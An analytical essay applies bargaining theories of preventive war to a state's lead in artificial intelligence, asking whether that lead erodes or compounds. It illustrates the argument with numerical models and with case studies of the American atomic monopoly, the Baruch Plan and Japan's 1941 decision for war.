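# Whether an AI Lead Shrinks or Grows, and Which Side Then Cannot Trust the Other

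## Why promises fail when power is shifting

A state that leads in artificial intelligence may see its rivals catch up, or it may use its AI to speed up AI research and extend its lead. Whichever side expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to be moderate later, which gives the other side a reason to act while it still can. The leader therefore cannot rely on its rivals' promises if its lead is shrinking, and the rivals cannot rely on the leader's promises if the lead is growing.

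The theory behind this comes from the study of war, which political scientists formally model as a kind of bargaining between two states that want the same territory, trade or influence and could each try to take it by force. A *commitment problem* arises when a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. This can happen even if both sides are rational and well informed. It is enough that no one can enforce the deal and the balance of power between them is shifting.

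### Why costly wars are a puzzle

Leaders know before a war that it will kill people and destroy property. Both sides would have been better off agreeing at the start to whatever division of the stakes the war ends in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any explanation of war between rational leaders has to show what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

In his example, two players dispute $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus the $20 cost). Both players do better than fighting under any split that gives each more than $30, such as 50–50 or 65–35. A player's share in an acceptable split can range from $30 to $70, and the width of that range, $40, equals the combined cost of war.

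In general, let the stakes count as 1, let p be the probability that state A wins a war against state B, and let c(A) and c(B) be the two states' losses from fighting. A expects p − c(A) from war and B expects 1 − p − c(B). Both states prefer any division that gives A between p − c(A) and p + c(B) to war, and such divisions exist whenever either state loses anything by fighting. Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two states estimate it differently. It also assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the stakes finely or make up the difference with money or concessions on other matters.

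Several familiar explanations of war fail this test. The absence of a world government explains why nothing prevents a state from attacking, but not why the state would attack when a deal would avoid the losses of war. An expected gain from war is not a sufficient explanation either. Both players in the $100 quarrel expect to gain $30 from fighting, but they should still settle.

Private information is one explanation that does pass. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan's leaders had better intelligence and knew more about their own army's quality, but they could not prove to the Russians that their odds were this good without revealing how they planned to win. Each state has a reason to bluff, so each has a reason to disbelieve the other, and they fail to find a deal that exists in principle.

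The other explanation is the commitment problem. Fearon also allowed for stakes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, though he doubted that they matter much in practice. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these cases are commitment problems too. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. This fails because the loser would refuse to accept the result.

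Another reason Powell looked past private information is that it explains some wars poorly. If ignorance causes wars, fighting should become less likely as the two sides learn about each other. Yet some civil wars go on for many years, long after both armies have learned how strong the other is. In 1939, Britain moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to give it to him. To isolate other possible causes, Powell studied models in which both sides know everything relevant and asked when they would still fight.

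### What the declining side fears

When the balance of power is changing, the *rising side* expects its power to grow relative to the other's, and the *declining side* expects its own to shrink. A *preventive attack* is one a state makes now because it expects to be in a worse position later.

Fearon argues that a declining side launches such attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker. The usual explanation is that it fears being attacked later, when it will be too weak to resist. But on his view, war will still harm the stronger rival then, so the rival should prefer to extract concessions without fighting.

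German leaders in 1914 watched Russian military power grow. Even if Russia never meant to attack anyone, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Austria-Hungary, and Vienna would have had to put up with it. Russian leaders might have been glad to promise restraint to keep Germany and Austria from attacking, but nobody could have held them to it once their army was stronger. Fearon says that such a deal was therefore not worth proposing. He thinks this logic only partly explains the First World War, and suggests that it made Berlin more willing to run a risk that other causes, such as misjudgement of what Russia and Britain would do, turned into a war.

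In Fearon's model, each state understands the other perfectly and knows that the other would like to avoid a war, so the distrust does not come from hidden motives. The rising side can't be trusted to keep offering generous terms because it will have no reason to once the declining side would accept less. The declining side can't commit itself either. If it could bind itself now to fight later rather than give way, its rival would gain no leverage from growing stronger, and the declining side would not need to attack today. But both sides know that when the time comes, the declining side will lose less by giving way than by fighting.

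*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) had already traced the same structure through models of coups, civil wars and bureaucratic politics. The clearest example is a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a poor majority governs and a coup is worthwhile for a rich elite only in bad times, such as a severe recession. The poor would like to buy the rich off with low taxes, but one period of low taxes is not enough, and normal times will probably return in the next period. The threat of a coup will then be gone, and the poor will want to raise taxes again. The rich expect this, so they stage the coup during the recession.

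Wars, coups and secessions share the same sequence. A side that is temporarily weak wants to offer concessions to a side that is temporarily strong, to keep it from using force. The weak side can hand over only so much at once, so it has to spread the concessions over time. But power will shift in its favor before it finishes, and it will then stop making them. The strong side foresees this and uses force while it has the advantage.

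Powell gave the mechanism a general form. Call everything there is to divide, now and in future, B. Let M(declining) be what the declining side could secure by force today, and M(rising, next) what the rising side could secure by force one period later. The weight δ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much each side values a period compared with the one before it. Peace is impossible if

M(declining) + δ × M(rising, next) > B.

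Each side must get at least what it could take by fighting, and together these amounts exceed what there is to divide. This happens when the shift in power is larger than the saving from avoiding a fight. Powell speaks of "large, rapid" changes because a small shift leaves enough of the saving to satisfy both sides. In his 2006 article, he analyzed a war that destroys a fraction d of the stakes, between two sides that care about the future almost as much as the present. They are sure to fight if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the probability of victory. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, a change of more than one ninth is enough.

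Game theorists have proved that patient rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can do better, since each can punish the other for cheating. Powell points out that these results assume the players face the same situation every time, and a shift in power changes the situation.

It is unclear how often military power shifts this fast. Powell suspected that differences in economic growth shift it too slowly to cause war in this way, although he added that it is hard to say what numbers would be realistic for such a simple model. He thought the best direct evidence for the mechanism came from legislatures, where one election can turn a majority into a minority overnight. Applying the theory to a particular rivalry therefore requires evidence that power is shifting fast enough, which a trend alone does not provide.

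The 2006 article extends the mechanism to two related problems. The first is *preemptive* attack, which exploits the advantage of striking first. A state that pauses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which in Powell's terms is itself a sudden shift in power. The second is conceding a source of strength, which can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed.

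Powell also describes a route to war that needs no shift in power. A state that can deter its rival indefinitely, and expects no decline, may still prefer to fight if continued deterrence costs more than trying to remove the threat. He quotes President Eisenhower, who wrote in 1953 that the endless expense of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

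### Being ahead is different from rising

This mechanism depends on the difference between what a side could take by force today and what it could take later, not on which side is ahead. Either a weak or a strong state can lose power relative to the other.

The best-known account of shifting power combines the two questions. It comes from the Greek historian Thucydides, who explained the Peloponnesian War by the growth of Athens and the fear that this caused in Sparta. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen modern parallels over five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. By definition, the ruling power in these cases is ahead and declining while the challenger is behind and rising, so a weak state that was falling further behind could never enter the list as the declining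 side.

Realist scholars drew practical advice from the same picture. In the strict version, as *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) summarizes it, prudence requires a dominant power in decline to attack its challenger. The article notes that power shifts have only sometimes led to war and attributes the difference to type of government. It argues that authoritarian leaders in decline prefer preventive war and that no democracy has ever started one. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Fearon's reading of the 1991 war over Kuwait, which the United States led. Fearon thinks the war was meant to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the world's oil supply and the bargaining leverage that would come with it. A simpler explanation, which the theory itself offers, is that many power shifts were too small or too slow to lead to war.

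Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), emphasized decline relative to a rising adversary. He expected the motive for preventive war to grow with the speed of a state's military decline, with how inferior it will eventually be, and with the likelihood of a later war. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on a later war, since the terms of a later peace may be bad enough to motivate fighting now. Neither argument requires the declining state to be the stronger one today.

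In what follows, "leader" and "laggard" therefore refer only to who is ahead now. An *eroding lead* is one that both sides expect to shrink. The leader is then the declining side, and it cannot trust the laggard's promises because nobody can hold the laggard to moderate terms once it has caught up. A *compounding lead* is one that both sides expect to widen because being ahead speeds up further progress. The laggard is then the declining side, and it cannot trust the leader's promises. An AI lead could compound because the leader might use its AI to improve its AI faster than others can. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) and concludes that the risk of war in that period is significant.

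### A small model with four cases

A numerical example shows how the direction of change and the present balance interact. It uses Fearon's model, slightly simplified and rewritten from the declining side's point of view.

Two sides dispute a stream of benefits that is the same size in every period and never ends. The declining side could secure a share p of the stream by force now, but only a smaller share, p′, after a single shift in power. War reduces its payoff by a share k of the stream's total value, whenever the war takes place. As before, δ is the weight on each period relative to the one before. The present period's benefits make up 1 − δ of the stream's total value, or a tenth if δ is 0.9.

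Fighting now is worth p − k to the declining side. To keep the peace, the rising side can offer at most everything that is at stake today, which is worth 1 − δ. From the next period on, it will leave the declining side only what a war would then bring it, p′ − k, or nothing if that figure is below zero. If p′ is at least as large as k, the best available peace is worth (1 − δ) + δ(p′ − k). The declining side fights if p − k is larger than that, and rearranging gives

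p − δp′ > (1 − δ)(1 + k).

With δ = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11. The table applies this to two declining leaders and two declining laggards. The war and peace columns give shares of the total value.

| Declining side | War now | Best peace | p − δp′ | Result (threshold 0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader falling from 0.7 to 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.250 | Fights |
| Leader falling from 0.7 to 0.66 | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.106 | Keeps the peace |
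| Laggard falling from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.210 | Fights |
| Laggard falling from 0.15 to 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.060 | Keeps the peace |

In the first case, some deals would leave both sides better off than war. Suppose war would also lower the laggard's expected share by a tenth of the total, so that fighting now is worth 0.2 to it. If the declining leader could keep 65 per cent of the benefits for ever, it would have 0.65 instead of the 0.6 that war offers, and the laggard would have 0.35 instead of 0.2. But after the shift the two sides would be equal and the leader could get only 0.4 by fighting, so the laggard would cut the leader's share to 0.4.

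In the third case, the leader rather than the laggard cannot make its promise believable. Both sides would do better than in a war if the laggard kept a quarter of the benefits permanently. The laggard can expect only 0.2 from war, and the leader, which would keep three quarters, can expect only 0.6. But after the shift, the laggard would gain nothing from a war once its losses from fighting were counted, so the leader would have no reason to leave it anything.

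Being ahead still makes some difference. The condition for war can also be written as p − p′ > (1 − δ)(1 + k − p′), where the right-hand side is the threshold the drop in power must exceed. A leader falling from 0.7 to 0.65 fights, because it loses 0.05 and its threshold is 0.045. A laggard falling from 0.15 to 0.1 loses just as much but does not fight, because its threshold is 0.1. The thresholds differ because being handed everything for one period adds little for a side that could take most of it anyway, but a great deal for a side that could take hardly any. In this example, a declining side that can secure less than a fifth of the stakes by force never fights, however far it is about to fall.

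The cost of war, k, also affects the two sides differently. If k rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a leader falling from 0.7 to 0.5 still attacks. War is now worse for the leader, but so is the later peace, because a rival who knows that war is expensive can force it to accept less. A laggard falling from 0.3 to 0.1 already gets zero in the later peace, so a higher k cannot make that peace worse, and a cost of 0.2 is enough to stop it from attacking.

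Patience usually helps people cooperate, but here it makes war more likely. If δ rises to 0.99, the threshold drops to 0.011, and a leader that accepted a decline from 0.7 to 0.66 at the lower δ now attacks. It cares more about the long future in which it will be weaker, and less about what its rival can give it today.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Both sides know all the numbers, and both are risk-neutral. The war settles the dispute permanently. The shift happens once, at a known time, and nobody can slow it down. Bargaining over the shift itself, which this rules out, may be the most promising solution. The rising side has nothing to offer today beyond the stakes, and it dictates the terms of the later peace.

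That last assumption matters a great deal. Powell's 2004 article contains a stricter test, in which the declining side keeps everything that later peace saves and the rising side gets only what it could get by fighting. If war costs each side a tenth, the later peace is worth p′ + 0.1 to the declining side instead of p′ − 0.1. For the leader falling from 0.7 to 0.5, the best peace rises from 0.46 to 0.64, which beats the 0.6 it can get from war. The leader would have to fall below about 0.46 before war became unavoidable, and the laggard starting at 0.3 would have to fall almost to zero. Powell's test identifies shifts so large that no division of the gains from peace can prevent war. The small model also identifies smaller shifts, which lead to war only because the rising side will be able to take all of those gains.

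### When the shift is slow

The danger described so far comes from sudden change. Colin Krainin modelled long-term shifts in power and found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, which may come after the shift has begun. The small model can illustrate both findings, though the numbers here are not his.

Suppose the declining side's share falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in twenty steps of 0.02, δ is 0.99, and each side would lose a tenth of the total by fighting. No single step comes close to meeting Powell's test. At the first step, the declining side could take 0.6 by fighting now, and the rising side could take 0.22 by fighting one period later. Together that is about 0.82 of the total, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. After all twenty steps, however, the rising side could take 0.6, which is worth about 0.49 today when discounted over twenty periods. Together with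 the 0.6 that the declining side can take now, that makes 1.09, which is more than the total. Even if the rising side accepted nothing for twenty periods, there would not be enough to satisfy both sides, so the peace has to break down at some point.

The calculation does not settle when war will start, and the declining side does not always do best to attack at once. Return to δ = 0.9, and suppose that a leader's share slips from 0.7 to 0.66 and then drops to 0.46. The leader in the table accepted the same first step, because everything its rival could offer today was worth slightly more than the loss. The rival also gains from the delay, even if it has to give up all of today's benefits and fight in the next period. It will then fight from a better position, which is worth 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.216 to it today, compared with 0.2 for fighting now. Once the leader is at 0.66, the next drop is too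 large for any concession to cover, and it attacks. An observer who saw the leader give ground peacefully in the first period would have no reason from that alone to expect a war in the second.

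## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but its officials expected the Soviet Union to build its own. This made the United States both the leader and the declining side. If large, expected shifts in power cause preventive wars, this shift was likely to cause one. Several American officers and the Secretary of the Navy argued for war, but the government never adopted the idea, and the monopoly ended without a war.

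### How long the lead would last

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, thought the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the bomb, had a low opinion of Soviet ability and thought twenty years more likely. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that Conant called this figure "highly unsafe".

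*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates intelligence analysts made from 1946 onwards. The table lists them beside the size of the American stockpile, using figures the government later declassified. Some other published counts of the stockpile are higher.

| Year | American bombs | Estimated date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | In 3 to 4 years (Bush and Conant) or 20 years (Groves) |
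| 1946 | 9 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| 1948 | 50 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | The same, repeated on 24 August |

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September. According to the National Security Archive, a CIA paper produced three days before the announcement still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

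The analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Prewar surveys had shown little high-grade ore there, and the United States and Britain had taken control of the best sources elsewhere. From December 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium metal, while the whole United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. The analysts still concluded that the Soviet Union could not have the ore for such a programme, but it was mining usable deposits in the Urals and working with ore that often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium.

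In the summer of 1949, the US government believed its atomic monopoly would most probably last another four years. Its stockpile was growing fast. A president who wanted to attack in 1946 would have had nine bombs and good reason to expect many more if he waited. For most of the period, the country's ability to fight an atomic war improved even as the end of its monopoly approached.

### The Baruch Plan

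Washington also tried to negotiate an agreement under which no country would have the bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, assisted by a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, published a plan for an international agency to own or run every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the mines. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. Peaceful and military work share much of the same process, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its uranium.

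Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose as negotiator, added punishments to the plan and presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, which is the text of Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), sets out roughly this order:

1. Governments agree on a treaty that creates an International Atomic Development Authority and fixes punishments for violations. No great power can veto a punishment.
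2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. The Authority takes over all dangerous plants, and licenses and inspects the others. The United States gives it information and facilities as each stage requires.
4. Once the system is working and the punishments are in place, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over the rest of its know-how.

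Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up a system of control. The great powers would keep their veto.

American officials feared disarming first. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent its armies home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces, so giving up the American monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger power. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States must not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

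Under Baruch's sequence of steps, the Soviet Union would have had to take the greater risk. It would have revealed its ore deposits, admitted foreign managers and inspectors, and given up its own bomb project, while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Soviet officials could read too, had reassured American readers that if the scheme broke down during the transition, all the working plants would be in the United States. The Soviets also had reason to fear inspection itself because, as Wu notes, their government valued Western ignorance of how weak the country was after the war.

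The United States never said at which stage it would destroy its bombs. The majority on the UN commission supported the American plan and held that the United States should destroy them once the safeguards gave security to all. The commission would also decide when each stage was complete. It approved its first report in December 1946 by ten votes, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, so Soviet officials could expect to lose any vote on whether it was time for the United States to disarm.

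Over the longer run the United States was the declining side, since the Soviet Union could end the monopoly by continuing to work on its bomb. The American plan for international control of atomic energy would have stopped that work while the United States still had its own bombs, and would have given American officials a much clearer picture of Soviet industry. Nothing would then have forced them to complete the last step and give up the bombs. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to trust the United States during the transition, even though the United States had more to fear from the future. Finland had faced a similar difficulty in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some of its islands.

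A different order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Documents from his archive, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In November 1946, after Americans criticised the Soviet proposals for leaving out control, Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection bodies. But in the later talks Soviet negotiators accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants and proposed almost nothing to deal with hidden ones.

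Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This leaves open whether Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did or because he did not believe their promises. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied these years for lessons about later technologies. They concluded that radical schemes of this kind can attract broad support, but that the support may be fragile and cynical. The talks continued without result until November 1949, by which time the monopoly they were meant to replace had ended.

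### The case for attacking first

The most open advocates of preventive war were in the armed forces. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found that even they often wrote cryptically, because the idea went against the American ideal of never striking first.

General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College from 1947, argued that a country commits an act of war as soon as it builds a force intended to destroy the United States. Attacking that force before it could be used would then count as defence. Admiral Ralph Ofstie wrote a classified memo that strongly favoured a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. He also sat on the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. In 1947 the board recommended that the country rethink what it regarded as aggression, so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff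 marked the paragraphs containing this recommendation for the president's attention and did not try to discredit them.

The loudest calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet atomic test. In August, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards, Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

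Some of these proposals concern preemption more than prevention. The Bikini board, for example, was mainly worried about an enemy preparing a surprise attack. Anderson's argument is preventive, since it would justify war against a force that was still being built. But he and most of the others feared a Soviet atomic attack, not the later concessions that Fearon emphasizes. Matthews came closest to Fearon's reasoning because he wanted to use American strength, while it lasted, to force a settlement.

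### Why the government waited

Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, and that the country did not believe in aggression or preventive war. His objection mattered because the decision was his. It also fits the claim that democracies do not start preventive wars, but the case is weak evidence because a preventive war also had poor military prospects.

American planners did not expect the bomb to win a war quickly. Their first plan for a war with the Soviet Union, drawn up in 1946, called for atomic attacks from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilized for a possible invasion. Meanwhile, Soviet armies could overrun much of Western Europe. By 1948 the planners hoped that American and British troops could retreat in good order and hold the Rhine. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, concluded that an atomic attack on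 seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even unite people behind their government.

There was also little sense that war was coming anyway. Military studies predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major conflict for several years, and Steury notes that CIA analysts consistently judged Soviet moves unlikely to lead to an attack on the West.

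After the Soviet test, the American government chose to rearm. Between February and April 1950, a team under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote the strategy paper NSC 68, which considered preventive war and rejected it. NSC 68 argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government give in. It also warned that the Soviet army could still go on to dominate most of Europe and Asia. It recommended a very large increase in military spending instead of preventive war.

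The small model from the previous section seems at first to predict war here. In that model, a leader that expects to fall from 0.7 to 0.5 attacks even when war is destructive, and losing an atomic monopoly looks at least as serious as that fall.

The model goes wrong partly because the United States had less power to lose than the word "monopoly" suggests, and lost it slowly. A few dozen bombs did not enable it to take most of what it wanted by force. The day after the Soviet test, it had about 170 bombs and the Soviet Union had hardly any. The Soviet Union needed years to build enough bombs and aircraft to threaten American cities, and for part of that time the United States was adding bombs quickly too. Washington therefore didn't have much reason to attack in any single year.

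Some of the model's assumptions also fail in this case. It assumes that war settles the dispute permanently, whereas the Harmon Report suggested that bombing would leave the Soviet Union damaged, hostile and able to rebuild. Suppose that war only postpones the leader's fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The leader holds 0.7 for n periods and then gets the same poor terms, worth 0.4 a period, that it would have had without a war. With δ = 0.9 and a war that costs it a tenth of the total, fighting is worth

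0.6 − 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ.

The best available peace is worth 0.46. War is worth only 0.457 if it causes a delay of seven periods, so an attack is better than peace only if the delay lasts at least eight. Without an invasion and occupation, nobody could promise Truman a delay of any particular length.

The model also assumes that everyone knows when the shift will come and that nobody can slow it down. American estimates of the date ran from 1948 to 1965, and the official one was wrong by almost four years. NSC 68 was a plan to slow the decline by spending money. *Peaceful Uncertainty* studies a model in which states have to estimate future shifts from past and present strength. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but that the usual models predict too many wars because they leave out this uncertainty.

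### When the rising side chooses to arm

Another assumption is that the shift in power happens without anyone choosing it. That may be reasonable for economic growth, but the Soviet Union decided to build its bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments of this kind. A state deciding whether to arm has to consider how its rival will respond, so the threat of preventive war may deter it from arming.

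A variant of the small model shows how this works, using illustrative numbers that are not theirs. The leader would win a war with probability 0.7, or 0.5 once the laggard has completed an arms programme. War costs each side a tenth of the total, and δ is 0.9. This time the two sides share the gains from peace equally, so they divide the benefits 70–30 before the shift and 50–50 after it. The programme takes one period, and its cost is negligible.

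| Outcome | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| The laggard does not arm | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The laggard arms and the leader lets it | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| The leader attacks before the programme is complete | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If the leader can see the programme, it will attack, because attacking gives it 0.60 and allowing the programme gives it 0.52. Even if the laggard offered it all of today's benefits, the leader would get only 0.55. The laggard knows this and does not arm, because it gets 0.30 by not arming and 0.20 if it is attacked, so there is no war and no shift in power. If the programme would change the balance only slightly, the leader tolerates it, and again there is no war. Debs and Monteiro argue that large shifts rarely lead to war when both sides can see everything because the laggard does not attempt the shifts that the leader would fight to prevent.

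This result no longer holds if the laggard can arm in secret. If the leader attacks only when it has evidence, the laggard gains by arming secretly when the chance that the leader will find out in time is below about 64 per cent. The leader can work this out, so a lack of evidence no longer reassures it. If it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above about 56 per cent, it does better to attack without proof, and it may attack a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro find that this kind of mistake becomes more likely as preventive war becomes more effective, and they give the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example.

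In the late 1940s the threat of attack did not stop the Soviet Union from arming, and secrecy explains only part of this. Washington did not know how far the Soviet bomb project had got, but it knew the project existed. German physicists who came back from job interviews in the Soviet Union had described the work there, and the CIA knew where some of the uranium was being processed. A better explanation is that the United States would have lost too much in a preventive war for the threat to be believable. If each side loses three tenths of the total in a war instead of one tenth, the leader gets only 0.40 from attacking, so it does better to accept 0.52, even when it can watch the programme advance.

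This result depends on how the two sides divide the benefits of the later peace. If the laggard could dictate terms after catching up, as in the original model, the same leader would still attack. American restraint makes more sense if officials expected to bargain with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union on tolerable terms. The rearmament NSC 68 proposed was meant to ensure they could.

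## Japan in 1941 and the Serbs of Croatia in 1991

In the late 1940s the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union and expected to lose its lead, whereas Japan in 1941 was behind the United States and expected to fall further behind. The Serbs of Croatia in 1991 were a small minority in a country on its way to independence and had reason to expect its government to grow much stronger. Both Japan and the Serbs went to war. The side behind in AI would face a similar prospect if the leader's advantage compounded, although the American advantage over Japan grew for the simpler reason that the United States had about ten times as much industry.

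### The Japanese navy's forecast

In July 1940 Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which was to increase the tonnage of the American fleet by 70 per cent. The act called for 18 aircraft carriers, 6 battleships, 33 cruisers, 115 destroyers and 43 submarines (Record, *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, 2009).

*Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a postwar Japanese account, gives Japanese naval officers' reasoning about the shipbuilding gap with the United States. At the end of 1941 the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, and Japan had less than 320,000. The officers thought Japan would struggle to build even 200,000 tons a year and could manage at most 300,000 with its whole economy behind the effort. The United States could build five or six times as much without much difficulty.

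The table shows their projections, with Record's figure for the fleet in 1942. The Japanese aircraft counts cover only the navy, while the American counts also include army planes, because Japanese army pilots, unlike American ones, mostly could not fight over water.

| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the American | Expected Japanese naval aircraft production | Expected American aircraft production |
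|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 70–75% | – | – |
| 1942 | 65% | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | 50% | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | More than 100,000 |

In 1941 Japan's fleet was about 70 per cent as large as the American fleet. American planners assumed that a fleet lost a tenth of its effectiveness for every thousand nautical miles it sailed from its main base, so ten of their ships in the western Pacific would be as effective as seven Japanese ships. By that rule, Japan was about equal to the United States in Japanese waters in 1941, but would have five-sevenths of American strength there in 1943 and three-sevenths in 1944.

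The United States also had to keep part of its fleet in the Atlantic. In December 1941 Japan had ten aircraft carriers in the Pacific and the United States had three. Japan was behind in total strength, but for a few months it was ahead where it meant to fight.

### The oil embargo

The shipbuilding gap would have taken two or three years to become decisive, but a shortage of oil gave Japan less time. On 25 July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, from which they could attack Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. The next day President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. The British and Dutch supported the measure, and Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, calls its effect an economic blockade because Japan no longer had the dollars to buy what it needed.

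Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, and at least three quarters of the imports came from the United States. According to Record, Roosevelt had not intended to stop all the oil shipments. He thought a complete cut-off would drive Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies, and he wanted to keep it available as a threat. But Japanese buyers needed an export licence from the State Department and a permit from the Treasury to release their money, and hardliners in the two departments refused every request. When Roosevelt discovered this in August, he let the refusals stand, for reasons that are still unclear.

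Japan had enough oil in stock for 18 to 24 months of normal use. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. Teiichi Suzuki, who headed the board that planned the war economy, forecast that the blockade would cause Japan to collapse within two years.

The embargo sped up Japan's decline and also took away the benefits of peace in the meantime. In the small model, the laggard falling from 0.15 to 0.1 kept the peace only because the leader could give it everything at stake for one period. If the leader offers nothing now, peace is worth nothing to the laggard, and it fights even though war is worth only 0.05. So the earlier result that a very weak side does not fight depends on the leader being willing to give it something now. Otherwise, the laggard gives in only if it would lose more by fighting than it could hope to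 win.

The United States offered to restore trade, but it wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that it would next demand withdrawal from Manchuria, and perhaps Korea. In a paper for a conference with the Emperor on 6 September, the War and Navy ministries predicted that if Japan made concessions for the sake of a temporary peace, the United States, by then better armed, would be "sure to demand more and more concessions on our part". Japan was the declining side in a commitment problem. Renewed oil shipments would not have solved it, because Washington could have stopped them again once its new ships were ready.

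### Why they fought a war they doubted they could win

On 1 November 1941 Navy Minister Shimada told a conference of ministers and commanders that the navy had a very good chance in the early battles, but that he had little confidence in victory if the war lasted into a third year. Japan could keep negotiating, but if the talks failed later, it would have to start the war at a great disadvantage. Three days later Nagano admitted that Japan had no sure way of forcing the United States and Britain to submit.

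On 5 November the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, asked for war to begin in early December and explained why Japan could not wait. It would fall further behind in aircraft production. American defences in the Philippines were growing, and the British garrison in Malaya was already about eight times its size before the war in Europe. The Americans, British, Dutch and Chinese were coordinating their defences more closely. By spring the weather would allow fighting in Siberia and the northern Pacific, so Japan might face enemies on two fronts.

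None of these men had a plan for defeating the United States. They hoped to seize the oil, tin and rubber of Southeast Asia, fortify the islands around it, and inflict such heavy losses on the advancing Americans that the American public would tire of the war. The September paper said that nobody could expect the United States to surrender, but that American opinion might change after Japanese successes or a British defeat. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had warned the prime minister in 1940 that he could "run wild" for six months or a year and had no confidence beyond that.

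Record quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found the decision rational. Sagan saw "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives" rather than the rush to suicide that others had seen. A low chance of success is no reason to wait if the chance will be lower next year and not fighting would be almost as bad as losing.

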